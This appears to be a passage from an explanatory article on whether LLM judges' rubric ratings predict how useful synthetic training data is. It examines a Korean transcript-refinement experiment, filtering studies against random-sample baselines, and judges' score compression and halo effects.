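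The ratings ranked two of the six pairs correctly. A random ordering of four datasets would do this badly or worse 9 times in 24, so the result doesn't show that the ratings are worse than guessing. The four errors also share one cause, since both datasets made from rewritten transcripts have higher ratings and lower accuracy than both datasets made from the originals. Within each pool, the ratings were correctly higher for the filtered version. But they ranked the two pools in the wrong order, as the judge did with the terse and polished questions in the first section's invented example.

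### Was the test able to detect a difference?

All four datasets helped the models, so the small differences between them can't be put down to the data being useless. When Shin and Kim had the models answer the same questions with nothing to read, accuracy was 0.231, against 0.748 with the fully refined dataset, and every model did better with the dataset in both fields. Having any of the four datasets raised accuracy by about 0.5, while the best and worst of them differed by only 0.079.

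To test whether any extra text in the prompt would help, the models were also given pairs from the wrong field, such as finance pairs for a medical question. Accuracy fell to 0.100, below the score with no pairs. Four of the six models mostly stopped answering and scored between 0 and 0.07. The other two, both versions of EXAONE, kept answering and scored 0.225 and 0.218, close to or somewhat below their results without any data.

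*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also reports that irrelevant documents cut a model's factual scores by 30–40%. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual worry, that passages related to the question mislead a model into a wrong answer. In Flitto's test, though, most of the lost accuracy came from models giving no answer. The wrong-field control rules out a benefit from merely having more text, but because its irrelevant text lowered accuracy, the paper's gain of 0.648 over that control overstates what the data contribute. The gain of 0.517 over no text is a fairer figure.

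### Removing questions that favored one dataset's wording

A domain expert wrote 43 of the 163 test questions based on the session topics. An LLM wrote the other 120, with reference answers, from the corrected transcripts. Its reference answers could therefore share phrases with the datasets made from those transcripts. A model that repeated those phrases might score higher than one that stated the same facts in different words.

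Shin and Kim used a *wording filter* to remove such questions. They measured the share of each reference answer's four-character sequences that also appeared in the pairs from the same session, once for the fully refined dataset and once for the unrefined one. An answer that shares 50% of its sequences with the first and 35% with the second, for example, would have a gap of 15 percentage points. They kept a question only if its gap was at most 10.9 points in either direction, a threshold they took from the expert-written questions without looking at accuracy. This left 115 questions, 33 written by the expert and 82 by the LLM, and the accuracies above are for these questions.

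### A penalty for rewriting and no gain overall

The experiment had nine planned comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would produce at least one false finding about 37% of the time. Shin and Kim therefore divided the threshold by nine and required p < 0.0056. Three comparisons passed: the large gains over no data and over the wrong field, and the rewrite's penalty of 0.061 (p = 0.0015). The pair filter's gain of 0.018 did not pass (p = 0.025).

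The two stages together lowered accuracy by 0.020, which is not statistically significant. But a nonsignificant result does not show that an effect is absent, as Lakens warns in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). Before running the experiment, Shin and Kim set 0.045 as the smallest change in accuracy they would care about. That is 4.5% of the accuracy scale, matching the judges' gain of 0.18, which is 4.5% of a rating scale that spans four points. They would call two datasets equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.045 and +0.045. The interval ran from −0.040 to +0.001, so the datasets counted as equivalent.

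The conversion is only a convention, because a rating point does not correspond to a fixed amount of accuracy. The interval runs from a loss of four points to almost no gain, so the evidence against an improvement on these questions is stronger than the evidence for equality.

The rewrite's penalty may be less certain than its p-value suggests. The main analysis treats the 12 combinations of model and field as separate observations, but all six models read the same three pairs for a given question. If the rewritten pool lacked a good pair on some topic, all six would probably score lower on it. Suppose the average score on a question typically changed by 0.3 between two datasets. Over 115 questions, the standard error would be 0.3/√115, or 0.028. The penalty would then be 2.2 standard errors, short of the 2.8 that the stricter threshold requires. Shin and Kim's second analysis, which allows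 for differences between questions, sessions and models, gave a similar penalty of 0.058. But as they describe it, that analysis adjusts for a question's general difficulty and not for how well the question suits one dataset. They have released the individual marks, so others can check whether this affects the result.

Chance in the generation step could also matter, because the comparison uses one pool from each version of the transcripts. Another comparison suggests that this effect is small. Shin and Kim also built a dataset from transcripts by Whisper, a public speech recognition system. Measured against the in-house transcripts, the Whisper transcripts had a word error rate of 21 to 37%. With both optional stages off, accuracy differed by 0.009 between the two datasets, although that test used only 33 questions.

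### What did refining change?

The pair filter left 68% of the original pool and 64% of the rewritten pool unchanged, character for character. Its prompt forbids new factual claims, and Shin and Kim report that it changed a number or term in fewer than 1% of the pairs it rewrote. A pair that fails because it makes no sense outside the session can therefore pass after rewording, with no change to its facts. Average answer length also grew from 160 characters in the unrefined dataset to 192 in the fully refined one, mostly because of the pair filter.

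The evidence that it changed only presentation is incomplete. The published breakdown matches pairs by the exact wording of their questions, so it puts pairs with reworded questions in the same category as deleted pairs. That category makes up about a third of each pool. Since the four datasets differ in size by at most 6%, most of those pairs must have been kept but had their questions reworded, and the breakdown doesn't show how their answers changed.

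A second test measured how much new knowledge each dataset contained. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the datasets without any reference text, and each graded the other's answers. A question-answer pair counted as *novel* if the model missed the main point of its answer. The pair also had to contain real domain content and be factually correct, so that transcription errors wouldn't count as knowledge. Both models missed 35.6% of the pairs in the unrefined dataset, 36.1% with the rewrite, 36.9% with the pair filter and 36.5% with both. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

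This agrees with the retrieval result, but the test could hardly have detected a gain. More than 99% of the pairs already contained real domain content before refining, because even the unrefined dataset consists of text that an LLM tidied up while writing it. The pair filter also left most pairs unchanged. Among those that did change, the novel share was 4.2 percentage points higher in the original pool and 2.2 points higher in the rewritten one. Both intervals include zero, but the first extends to a gain of 8.8 points.

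Nobody knows why the rewrite lowered accuracy. For 95–98% of questions, at least one of the three retrieved pairs came from the correct session, so relevant material was still available. The correcting model might have introduced errors. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues found in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) that Gemini 2.5 Flash, correcting its own transcripts without the audio, introduced errors into 13–32% of those that were already correct. In one case it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". A pair about hearing loss could be medically sound and earn high ratings even if the speaker never mentioned it.

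But that explanation fits the Flitto experiment poorly. The rewriting model had two other transcripts as evidence, and the LLM that wrote most of the test questions also worked from corrected transcripts. Its reference answers would contain the same errors as the rewritten data, which would favor that data.

### The result depends on the test questions

The size of the penalty, and even the direction of the combined effect, change with the strictness of the wording filter. Shin and Kim repeated the analysis at nine settings:

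| Largest gap allowed (percentage points) | Questions kept | Rewrite minus neither | Both minus neither | Both and neither equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | −0.040 | −0.029 | No |
| 6 | 68 | −0.058 | −0.023 | Yes |
| 8 | 95 | −0.070 | −0.031 | No |
| **10.9 (chosen)** | **115** | **−0.061** | **−0.020** | **Yes** |
| 14 | 125 | −0.050 | −0.014 | Yes |
| 18 | 138 | −0.030 | +0.005 | Yes |
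| 25 | 148 | −0.022 | +0.009 | Yes |
| 40 | 158 | −0.006 | +0.031 | No |
| No limit | 163 | −0.007 | +0.023 | Yes |

Without the wording filter, the rewrite's penalty shrinks to 0.007, and the two stages together produce a small gain whose 95% interval excludes zero. The estimated combined effect is inside the equivalence bound at all nine settings, but the equivalence test requires the whole 90% interval to be inside, which happens at six. According to the paper's main text, the combined effect stays inside the bound at every setting, but this is true only of the estimates.

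The averages imply that the rewritten dataset scored roughly 0.12 higher than the unrefined one on the 48 excluded questions. Shin and Kim attribute this advantage to shared wording, which is plausible given where the reference answers came from. But a count of shared characters can't separate shared phrasing from shared facts. This matters because one of the rewrite's main purposes was to recover names. If a drug's name is spelled correctly only in the rewritten dataset, a reference answer with the correct name will overlap more with that dataset, and the wording filter may exclude a question on which the rewrite really helped.

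The claim that rewriting does harm therefore depends on the choice of questions, but the more modest claim that refining brought no large benefit holds regardless of that choice. Both stages together never added more than 0.031 at any setting, whereas having the data at all added about 0.5.

### Would training give a different answer?

Shin and Kim argue that having a model read a dataset is the most favorable test of its content, because a model in training absorbs only part of what it sees. On this view, data that don't help a model that can read them are unlikely to help one that has to learn from them. This is reasonable for facts, but training data can also teach a model how to reason or lay out an answer. Two of the five rubric dimensions, question quality and answer depth, reward reasoning over recall, and that reasoning may add little to a dataset's score on a reading test.

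Shin and Kim fine-tuned two model families on each dataset, with two runs each, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Models tuned on the fully refined data scored 0.51 percentage points higher than those tuned on the unrefined data, but the difference was not significant. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and only 9 of 96 results beat the model's score before tuning. Because the data so rarely helped, this test is a poor way to find out which version helps more. Shin and Kim treat it as a consistency check and did not try continued pretraining, which they consider the most natural use of these data.

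Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) did train on the rated data in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*. They compared five ways of selecting 64 synthetic examples for classifying news and sentiment in four African languages. Across eight combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between an LLM judge's rating of label correctness and the classifier's performance averaged 0.04. This result agrees with the earlier evidence but is only weak support, because they ran each combination once, individual correlations reached +0.90, and some classifiers barely learned the task.

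The clean recordings in Flitto's experiment also limit what it can show about rewriting. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) found in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* that models summarizing meetings could typically tolerate a word error rate of about 20% before their results became significantly worse. Rewriting can add little when the transcript is already accurate. On noisy recordings it might be worthwhile, and the ratings might then favor the more useful data. The experiment also covered only Korean talks in two fields and answering models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may use the retrieved pairs differently.

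### Newer judges and human experts made the same choice

The railway ratings came from GPT-4o, an old judge, but stronger judges in the Flitto study also preferred refined data that did no better in the retrieval test. GPT-4o was on Flitto's panel too, but Shin and Kim report separate averages for the two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. These were 3.41 with neither stage, 3.50 with the rewrite, 3.45 with the pair filter and 3.65 with both, which ranks the four conditions in the same order as the full panel did. Using both stages raised the stronger judges' average by 0.23, which implies a gain of only about 0.13 for the other two. The stronger judges' scores were also closer to the experts'.

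Faults of LLM judges, such as a preference for text written by the same model, are unlikely to be the only reason the refined pairs were rated higher, because six specialists in medicine and finance also preferred them. The specialists may well have been right that those pairs were more accurate and better explained. But they saw only 50 pairs from each dataset, so they could not judge what the other 2,600 or so covered.

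## Do rubric scores help when they filter examples within one dataset?

Flitto's pair filter reworded most of the pairs that failed its checks, so the experiment did not test keeping only the highest-rated examples. Other teams have tested this, and their results are the best evidence for rubric scores. The most informative tests compare the filtered examples with a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Without that control, a difference in results between the filtered set and the full pool could come from either the filtered set's smaller size or its higher ratings.

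### From one score to six

In an early study, *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used accuracy alone to filter Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. They had ChatGPT score each response from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, and fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. Both models scored higher on all four standard benchmarks than counterparts trained on about 9,000 random examples.

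The models scored higher with the filtered data in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.15 to 1.87 points. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, each model solved just one more problem with the filtered data. Discarding four fifths of the 52,002 examples also lowered both models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

DEITA, another method from 2023, used ChatGPT to rate complexity and quality. It also checked the chosen examples for similarity to one another, to keep the selection varied.

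In MDCure, Liu and colleagues also used their six-part rubric to filter examples, through a reward model trained to predict GPT-4o's scores. Two other models wrote the reward model's training pairs, so that their quality would vary. Liu and colleagues froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its last layer. They trained only the new layer, to reduce the average squared difference between its scores and GPT-4o's on criteria such as relevance.

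The reward model then scored the main pool, which GPT-3.5 had written. Liu and colleagues kept the 72,000 pairs with the highest weighted averages, just under a third of the pool. For comparison, they trained the same student models on a similar number of unfiltered pairs, and on pairs that GPT-3.5 had rated highly. The table shows average scores over 19 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions from several documents.

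| Student model | No added training | Unfiltered | GPT-3.5 filter | Reward-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base (250 million parameters) | 14.5 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| FlanT5-Large (750 million) | 24.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 25.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27.4 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 31.1 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.1 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 38.5 |

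The three datasets rank in the same order for all six models, and the reward model's selection beats unfiltered data by 1.2 to 4.4 points. The largest gain, for the 70-billion-parameter model, came mostly from avoiding the harm done by unfiltered data. Compared with no added training, the filtered data raised that model's average by only 1.4 points. On ECB+, a test of linking mentions of the same event in different articles, the model scored 25.1 before training, 3.6 after training on unfiltered pairs and 25.2 after training on the filtered pairs.

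The reward model's lead over GPT-3.5 doesn't show that six scores are better than one. GPT-3.5 gave each pair a single overall rating from 1 to 5, but it also used a different prompt and was a weaker judge than GPT-4o, whose scores the reward model had learned to imitate. Either the prompt or the weaker judge could explain the lead.

LLM judges also graded the models' outputs on two of the 19 test datasets, both summarization tasks. This could inflate the gains if judges prefer the writing of models trained on data that judges like. But filtering still helps on the other 17 datasets, which are scored in other ways. Excluding the two summarization datasets changes the gain over unfiltered data from 2.2 to about 2.0 points for FlanT5-Base, from 2.8 to 3.0 for Qwen2-7B, and from 4.4 to 3.4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

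Liu and colleagues also write that 12,000 filtered pairs "consistently" surpass 72,000 unfiltered ones. Across two student models and six benchmarks, the smaller set won nine of the twelve comparisons, tied two and lost one. One of the nine wins is doubtful, because the paper gives two scores for the unfiltered data and the filtered data beat only the lower one. For Qwen2-7B, the averages over the 19 datasets come to 30.0 for the filtered pairs and 29.9 for the unfiltered ones. Matching the larger set with a sixth of the data is still useful, although training took about half as many steps.

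### Which of the six dimensions mattered?

Liu and colleagues repeated the filtering, each time leaving out a different dimension and keeping 12,000 pairs. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages, and averages over the 19 datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Rating used for filtering | FlanT5-Base, HotpotQA | FlanT5-Base, average | Qwen2-7B, HotpotQA | Qwen2-7B, average |
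|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, multi-document dimensions doubled | 43.8 | 24.6 | 44.1 | 30.0 |
| All six, equal weights | 43.4 | 24.0 | 41.3 | 28.3 |
| Without relevance | 37.6 | 23.0 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
| Without coherence and factuality | 40.1 | 23.3 | 41.9 | 28.2 |
| Without creativity | 38.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Without context integration | 14.1 | 19.4 | 37.1 | 28.8 |
| Without document relationships | 40.9 | 23.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
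| Without complexity | 40.2 | 23.1 | 37.1 | 29.2 |

FlanT5-Base scored only 14.1 on HotpotQA when the rating used to filter its training data left out context integration, the use of several documents at once. It scored 31.7 after training on 72,000 unfiltered pairs, so filtering on five criteria was much worse than not filtering. One possible reason is answer length. HotpotQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Qwen2-7B lost only 7 points when the rating left out context integration, the same as when it left out complexity.

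The comparison with the top row is not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues gave the five remaining dimensions equal weights, so each removal also took away the extra emphasis on multi-document questions. The second row is the better baseline. Compared with it, every removal lowers FlanT5-Base's average, but five of the six raise Qwen2-7B's. The experiment therefore supports using all six dimensions only for FlanT5-Base.

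The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences are probably chance. For example, weighting the dimensions equally lowered Qwen2-7B's score on one summarization test by 13.8 points, while removing a dimension entirely lowered it by at most 2.3, which is odd because removal is the bigger change. Liu and colleagues also used 500 test questions from each of several benchmarks to choose the best saved version of each model, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

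### How hard is it to beat a random sample?

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, had much less favorable results for data selection, with none of the six methods they tested consistently beating random selection. They applied the methods to two large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with more than a million examples, and some 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method picked 10,000 examples, and the team compared these selections with five random samples of the same size.

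Xia and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", did not test judges such as GPT-4o. They considered it too expensive to have a stronger outside model score so many examples, so they tested only methods that don't need one. Of these, SelectIT is the closest to a rubric. The model to be trained, sometimes with a smaller model from the same family, rates each example from 1 to 5. SelectIT then adjusts the rating for the model's confidence and for how much its score changes when the prompt is reworded.

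| Student model and pool | SelectIT | Average of five random samples | Lowest and highest random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.99 | 58.11 | 57.04, 59.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.79 | 53.00 | 51.64, 54.01 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.72 | 59.16 | 58.52, 59.55 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 51.15 | 53.35 | 52.79, 54.35 |

SelectIT scored below the random average all four times, and once below the worst random sample. Xia and colleagues also report that none of the methods was significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or more. However, their test had little chance of detecting a gain of one or two points, because it pooled scores from different benchmarks, and those scores ranged from about 33 to 83.

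Two random samples of 10,000 from the same pool could produce averages as much as 2.4 points apart, which is more than the filter gained for three of MDCure's six student models. MDCure's samples of 72,000 should vary less, and the filtered data did better than the unfiltered data with all six models. But if all six trained on the same unfiltered sample, an unlucky draw would have affected every comparison.

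Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, compared selection by outside judges with random selection. They combined five public datasets into a pool of 300,000 examples and had three language models rate each one from 0 to 5 for qualities such as rarity, complexity and informativeness. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples chosen in different ways. Random selection scored 57.4 across five benchmarks, averaged over three samples.

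| Selection method | GPT-4o-mini ratings | Mistral-7B ratings | Llama-3.1-8B ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratings only (AlpaGasus) | 58.1 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| DEITA | 59.7 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| Ratings, then distinctiveness | 60.2 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Corrected ratings, then distinctiveness (DS2) | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

DS2, the team's own method, corrects ratings that look out of line with those of the most similar examples, then sorts the pool by corrected rating. Thousands of examples share each whole-number rating, so it breaks ties by how much an example differs from its nearest neighbors.

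Selecting by ratings alone gained 0.7 to 1.3 points over random selection. Adding the preference for distinctive examples raised the gain to between 1.8 and 3.3 points, so the ratings accounted for less than half of it. The gains were also uneven across benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, more than half of DS2's total improvement came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 2.3 points.

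Random selection is a strong baseline because a random sample resembles the pool it comes from. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found that choosing the most difficult examples often did no better than choosing at random. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how far each selection departed from the pool's mix of clusters. Models trained on selections that departed further did worse, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The difficulty scores came from the student model's behavior, not from a judge, but a judge's ratings could cause the same problem. If a judge gives its highest scores to one kind of question, a strict filter will keep too much of that kind.

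### Recent tests

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat generally performed better when trained on examples selected by DeepSeek-V3 than on random examples, with some exceptions at intermediate dataset sizes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) studies small models trained from scratch on human-written German web text. Choosing pages for educational quality raised the number of correct answers from 100 to 161 out of 1,000, as graded by Llama-3.3-70B. The total amount of training text was the same, but the model trained on the selected pages about three times.

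In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, a filter made almost no difference. The researchers rated examples of written-out reasoning for their structure and kept the top 15,607. They had predicted that training on these would beat training on the same number of random examples by more than 2 points. The filtered examples gave a score of 69.5 and the random ones 69.0, while training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

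In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) tested what a judging step contributes to their pipeline, which turns web documents into pairs of instructions and answers. A small judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps only pairs that score at least 4. The team trained 1.8-billion-parameter models with and without this step, on equal amounts of text from two collections.

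On MixEval, which grades answers against a reference, the judging step raised accuracy by 1.6 points for one collection and lowered it by 0.3 for the other. On the harder version of the test, the changes were −1.0 and zero. On MT-Bench-101, where an LLM grades answers out of 10 without a reference, scores rose from 2.6 to 2.8 and from 3.6 to 3.9. In direct comparisons graded by GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of the time with the larger collection but only 46.5% with the smaller. The filter may have done more to teach the models a style that LLM judges rate highly than to teach them to answer correctly.

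### Why can filtering work when average ratings are equal?

Shin and Kim note in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* that filtering studies show only that selecting examples by score trains a better model. These studies do not establish that a dataset with a higher average score is better than one from another source.

The first section showed how a shared bonus for style can reverse the order of two methods. Even without such a bias, a rating can filter well and still fail to rank methods. Suppose the company with the repair manuals generates 1,000 questions with each of two new methods. Each set has 200 broken questions with wrong answers. The judge gives every broken question a 2 and every sound one a 4. Method C's sound questions often repeat one another, while Method D's cover more of the manuals, so a sound question from D is worth twice as much for training, on average,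 as one from C. Broken questions have negative value in both sets.

| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| 800 sound questions | score 4, value 1 | score 4, value 2 |
| 200 broken questions | score 2, value −2 | score 2, value −2 |
| Average score | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average value, unfiltered | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Average value without the broken questions | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The scores are accurate for every question, and removing the 2s greatly improves both sets. But the two sets have the same average score before filtering (3.6) and after (4.0), even though D's questions are worth two to three times as much. The company would also do better with D's unfiltered output than with C's filtered output.

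Ratings usually vary more among examples from the same method than between methods. In the railway experiment, the three methods' average ratings were within 0.10 of one another. If a question's rating typically differs from its method's average by half a point, differences between the methods account for less than 1% of the total variance, and a filter can use the rest.

It can do so even if the rating follows usefulness only loosely. For bell-shaped distributions, the average gain in usefulness from keeping the highest-rated examples is

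$$\text{gain} = r \times \sigma_u \times i$$

where $r$ is the correlation between rating and usefulness within the pool, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of usefulness, and $i$ is how far the kept examples' average rating lies above the pool's, in standard deviations. Keeping the top third, roughly as Liu and colleagues did, makes $i$ about 1.1. With a weak correlation of 0.3, the kept examples are on average 0.33 standard deviations more useful than the pool. This may be why a reward model that agreed so poorly with two graduate students could still select better training data.

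The formula also suggests why some filters achieve nothing. If nearly all the examples are about equally useful, $\sigma_u$ is small and there is little to gain. In the invented example, if 20 of Method C's questions were broken instead of 200, removing them would raise the average value only from 0.94 to 1.0. Filters should help most when a pool contains many plainly bad examples, which judges can often recognize. *DKL* (2026) cleaned test questions by keeping only those that Llama 3.1 70B rated 10 out of 10. This removed about 71% of the questions that people had marked as ill-formed, but the filter was severe and cut the two sets of questions by 26% and 32%.

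Filtering a dataset can't add qualities that all of its examples lack. *PIKA* (2025) compares 30,000 examples from a new generation method, PiKa, with the 30,000 that a reward model chose as the best from an older dataset, Magpie-Pro. The student model trained on PiKa's examples scored 32.82 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of responses to everyday requests, against 20.86 for the one trained on the filtered Magpie-Pro examples. Difficulty ratings did separate the methods, averaging 7.39 for PiKa and 3.01 for the filtered set, but three LLM judges that compared PiKa with Magpie-Pro found only a slight difference in quality.

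## Why do judges give so many examples nearly the same score?

A judge scoring from 1 to 5 usually gives most responses one of just two or three scores. Researchers call this *score compression*, and with whole-number scores it leads to ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how often ties occur. It uses 5,000 prompts, each with two responses of which GPT-4 preferred one, and 12 judge models that rated each response separately. On the 1-to-5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises this to 92.6%, so the judge tied 42.5% of the pairs and scored the preferred response lower in 7.4%.

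Girrbach and colleagues also tried a finer scale, from 1 to 10. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the share of correct orders if a coin flip decides every tie.

| Judge and scale | Right order (%) | Tied (%) | Wrong order (%) | Right with coin flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 74.8 |
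| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 | 61.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 51.4 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 51.2 |

All three judges gave fewer ties on the longer scale, but only Llama became more accurate. InternLM gave half as many ties, but its new distinctions were wrong about as often as they were right, so the shorter scale was not what had kept it from telling those examples apart.

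### How much do judges compress?

Chat responses tend to get scores near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, perhaps because most responses look good when a judge sees only one at a time. Essay scores cluster in the middle. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. About 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human raters' scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

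*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures compression as a slope, the average rise in a judge's score when the human score rises by one level. With a slope of 0.4, essays that humans rate one level apart differ by only 0.4 on average in the judge's scores. On essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5, the slopes of five judges ranged from 0.29 for Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

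The slope between two human raters was only 0.50 because they often disagreed, so an essay that one of them scored unusually high tended to get a more ordinary score from the other. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that 0.50 is too low a benchmark for the judges, because they compared the judges with the average of two raters, which contains less random error than one rater's score. If half the variance in a single rating reflects real differences and half is error, averaging two ratings halves the error variance. A third human rater would then have a slope of about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67, against the average, and the judges' slopes are well below that.

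A judge that compresses its scores can still rank examples well. Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.48. A team that averages many scores can also still detect a difference between methods. If a judge halves every difference, the gap between two methods shrinks by half, but so does the spread of scores within each method, so the team needs no more ratings than before. Compression does harm when rounding turns small differences into ties, or when the judge's random error doesn't shrink along with the differences. It also misleads readers who see a gap of 0.10 on a five-point scale and assume it is trivial.

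### Full marks for everything

In the extreme case, every example gets the maximum score on a criterion. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems that write math and science activities for schools. The first used a single simple prompt, the second passed the work along a chain of specialized agents, and the third had several agents criticize each other's drafts. An LLM judge scored 120 activities on four criteria. It gave all 120 the full 3 points on each of two criteria, alignment with the learning objectives and active learning. Because those scores didn't vary, no number of further ratings could separate the systems on these two criteria. Total scores, out of 11, differed by at most 0.7 between systems using the same model.

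Twenty teachers scored some of the activities on the same four criteria, and their scores for active learning did differ significantly between systems (p = 0.014). Their written comments described much larger differences. They praised the third system for its creativity and for supplying worksheets, and complained that handouts from the first would need a lot of editing. But their total scores did not differ significantly either (p = 0.083), and they agreed with one another no more than they would by chance. The rubric was therefore part of the problem for both teachers and LLM judges. Nobody tested the activities on students, so it is unknown whether the system teachers liked best would have taught more.

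### Scores that rise and fall together

A judge's scores on different rubric dimensions are often correlated, so a rubric with six dimensions gives a method fewer than six independent chances to stand out. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly followed a single underlying factor. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), pairwise correlations among five rubric criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60.

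Correlated scores add less information than their number suggests. If $k$ scores vary equally and have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average, as a fraction of the variance of one score, is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

For six scores with a correlation of 0.6, this is 4/6, or 0.67. Averaging 1.5 independent scores would give the same figure.

Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a careful writer tends to be both correct and complete. The rest may be a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences the separate scores. To measure this effect, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined the correlation that remained between essay scores after accounting for essay quality and judge strictness. The median remaining correlation was 0.31 when six inexpensive judges scored all five criteria in one reply, and 0.16 when they scored each criterion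 in a separate call. Trained human raters also show a halo effect, and the paper found no credible evidence that it is stronger in LLM judges.

The other criteria in a prompt can also change a score directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the scores judges gave when they rated several criteria at once with the scores they gave when they rated each criterion separately. With three criteria on a 1-to-5 scale, Qwen3-32B's individual scores matched about 70% of the time, but all three matched for only 41% of responses. Random variation can't explain this, because the judges gave the same scores at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. The railway ratings came from the MDCure prompt, which requires all six scores at once, so both effects could have influenced them.

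Some judges do distinguish between dimensions. StateGen, a PayPal system, generates conversations between customers and AI agents, then has a judge score each one on eight axes. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of 49,331 conversations. Three axes (reasoning quality, communication and error handling) correlated with one another above 0.85, so they were close to being one score. But the two axes for hallucination, meaning invented facts or tool results, correlated at only about 0.21 with whether the agent achieved the customer's goal. An agent can invent a refund and still leave the customer satisfied, so it makes sense to score hallucination and goal achievement separately.

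A ceiling effect may explain part of the low correlation. The average score for avoiding invented tool calls was 9.66 out of 10, and correlations tend to be weaker when most scores are near the maximum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two hallucination axes still correlated at 0.66. But Khedar and colleagues had not checked the judge against human ratings, so these results don't prove that any of the scores is accurate.

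### Does the wording of the rubric decide the score?

If a judge responds mainly to the wording of a criterion and not to the text it is scoring, every method will get about the same average. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this in yes-or-no judgments of medical answers. They trained a classifier on the text of the criteria alone, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This result could be harmless, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

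The results of their next tests are harder to explain in other ways. They used 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. A judge that followed the criterion would give the two answers opposite verdicts, but the judge they tested did so in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as it should have in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed texts, some of which may not have been true opposites. The results give reason to doubt small judges, but stronger ones may do much better.

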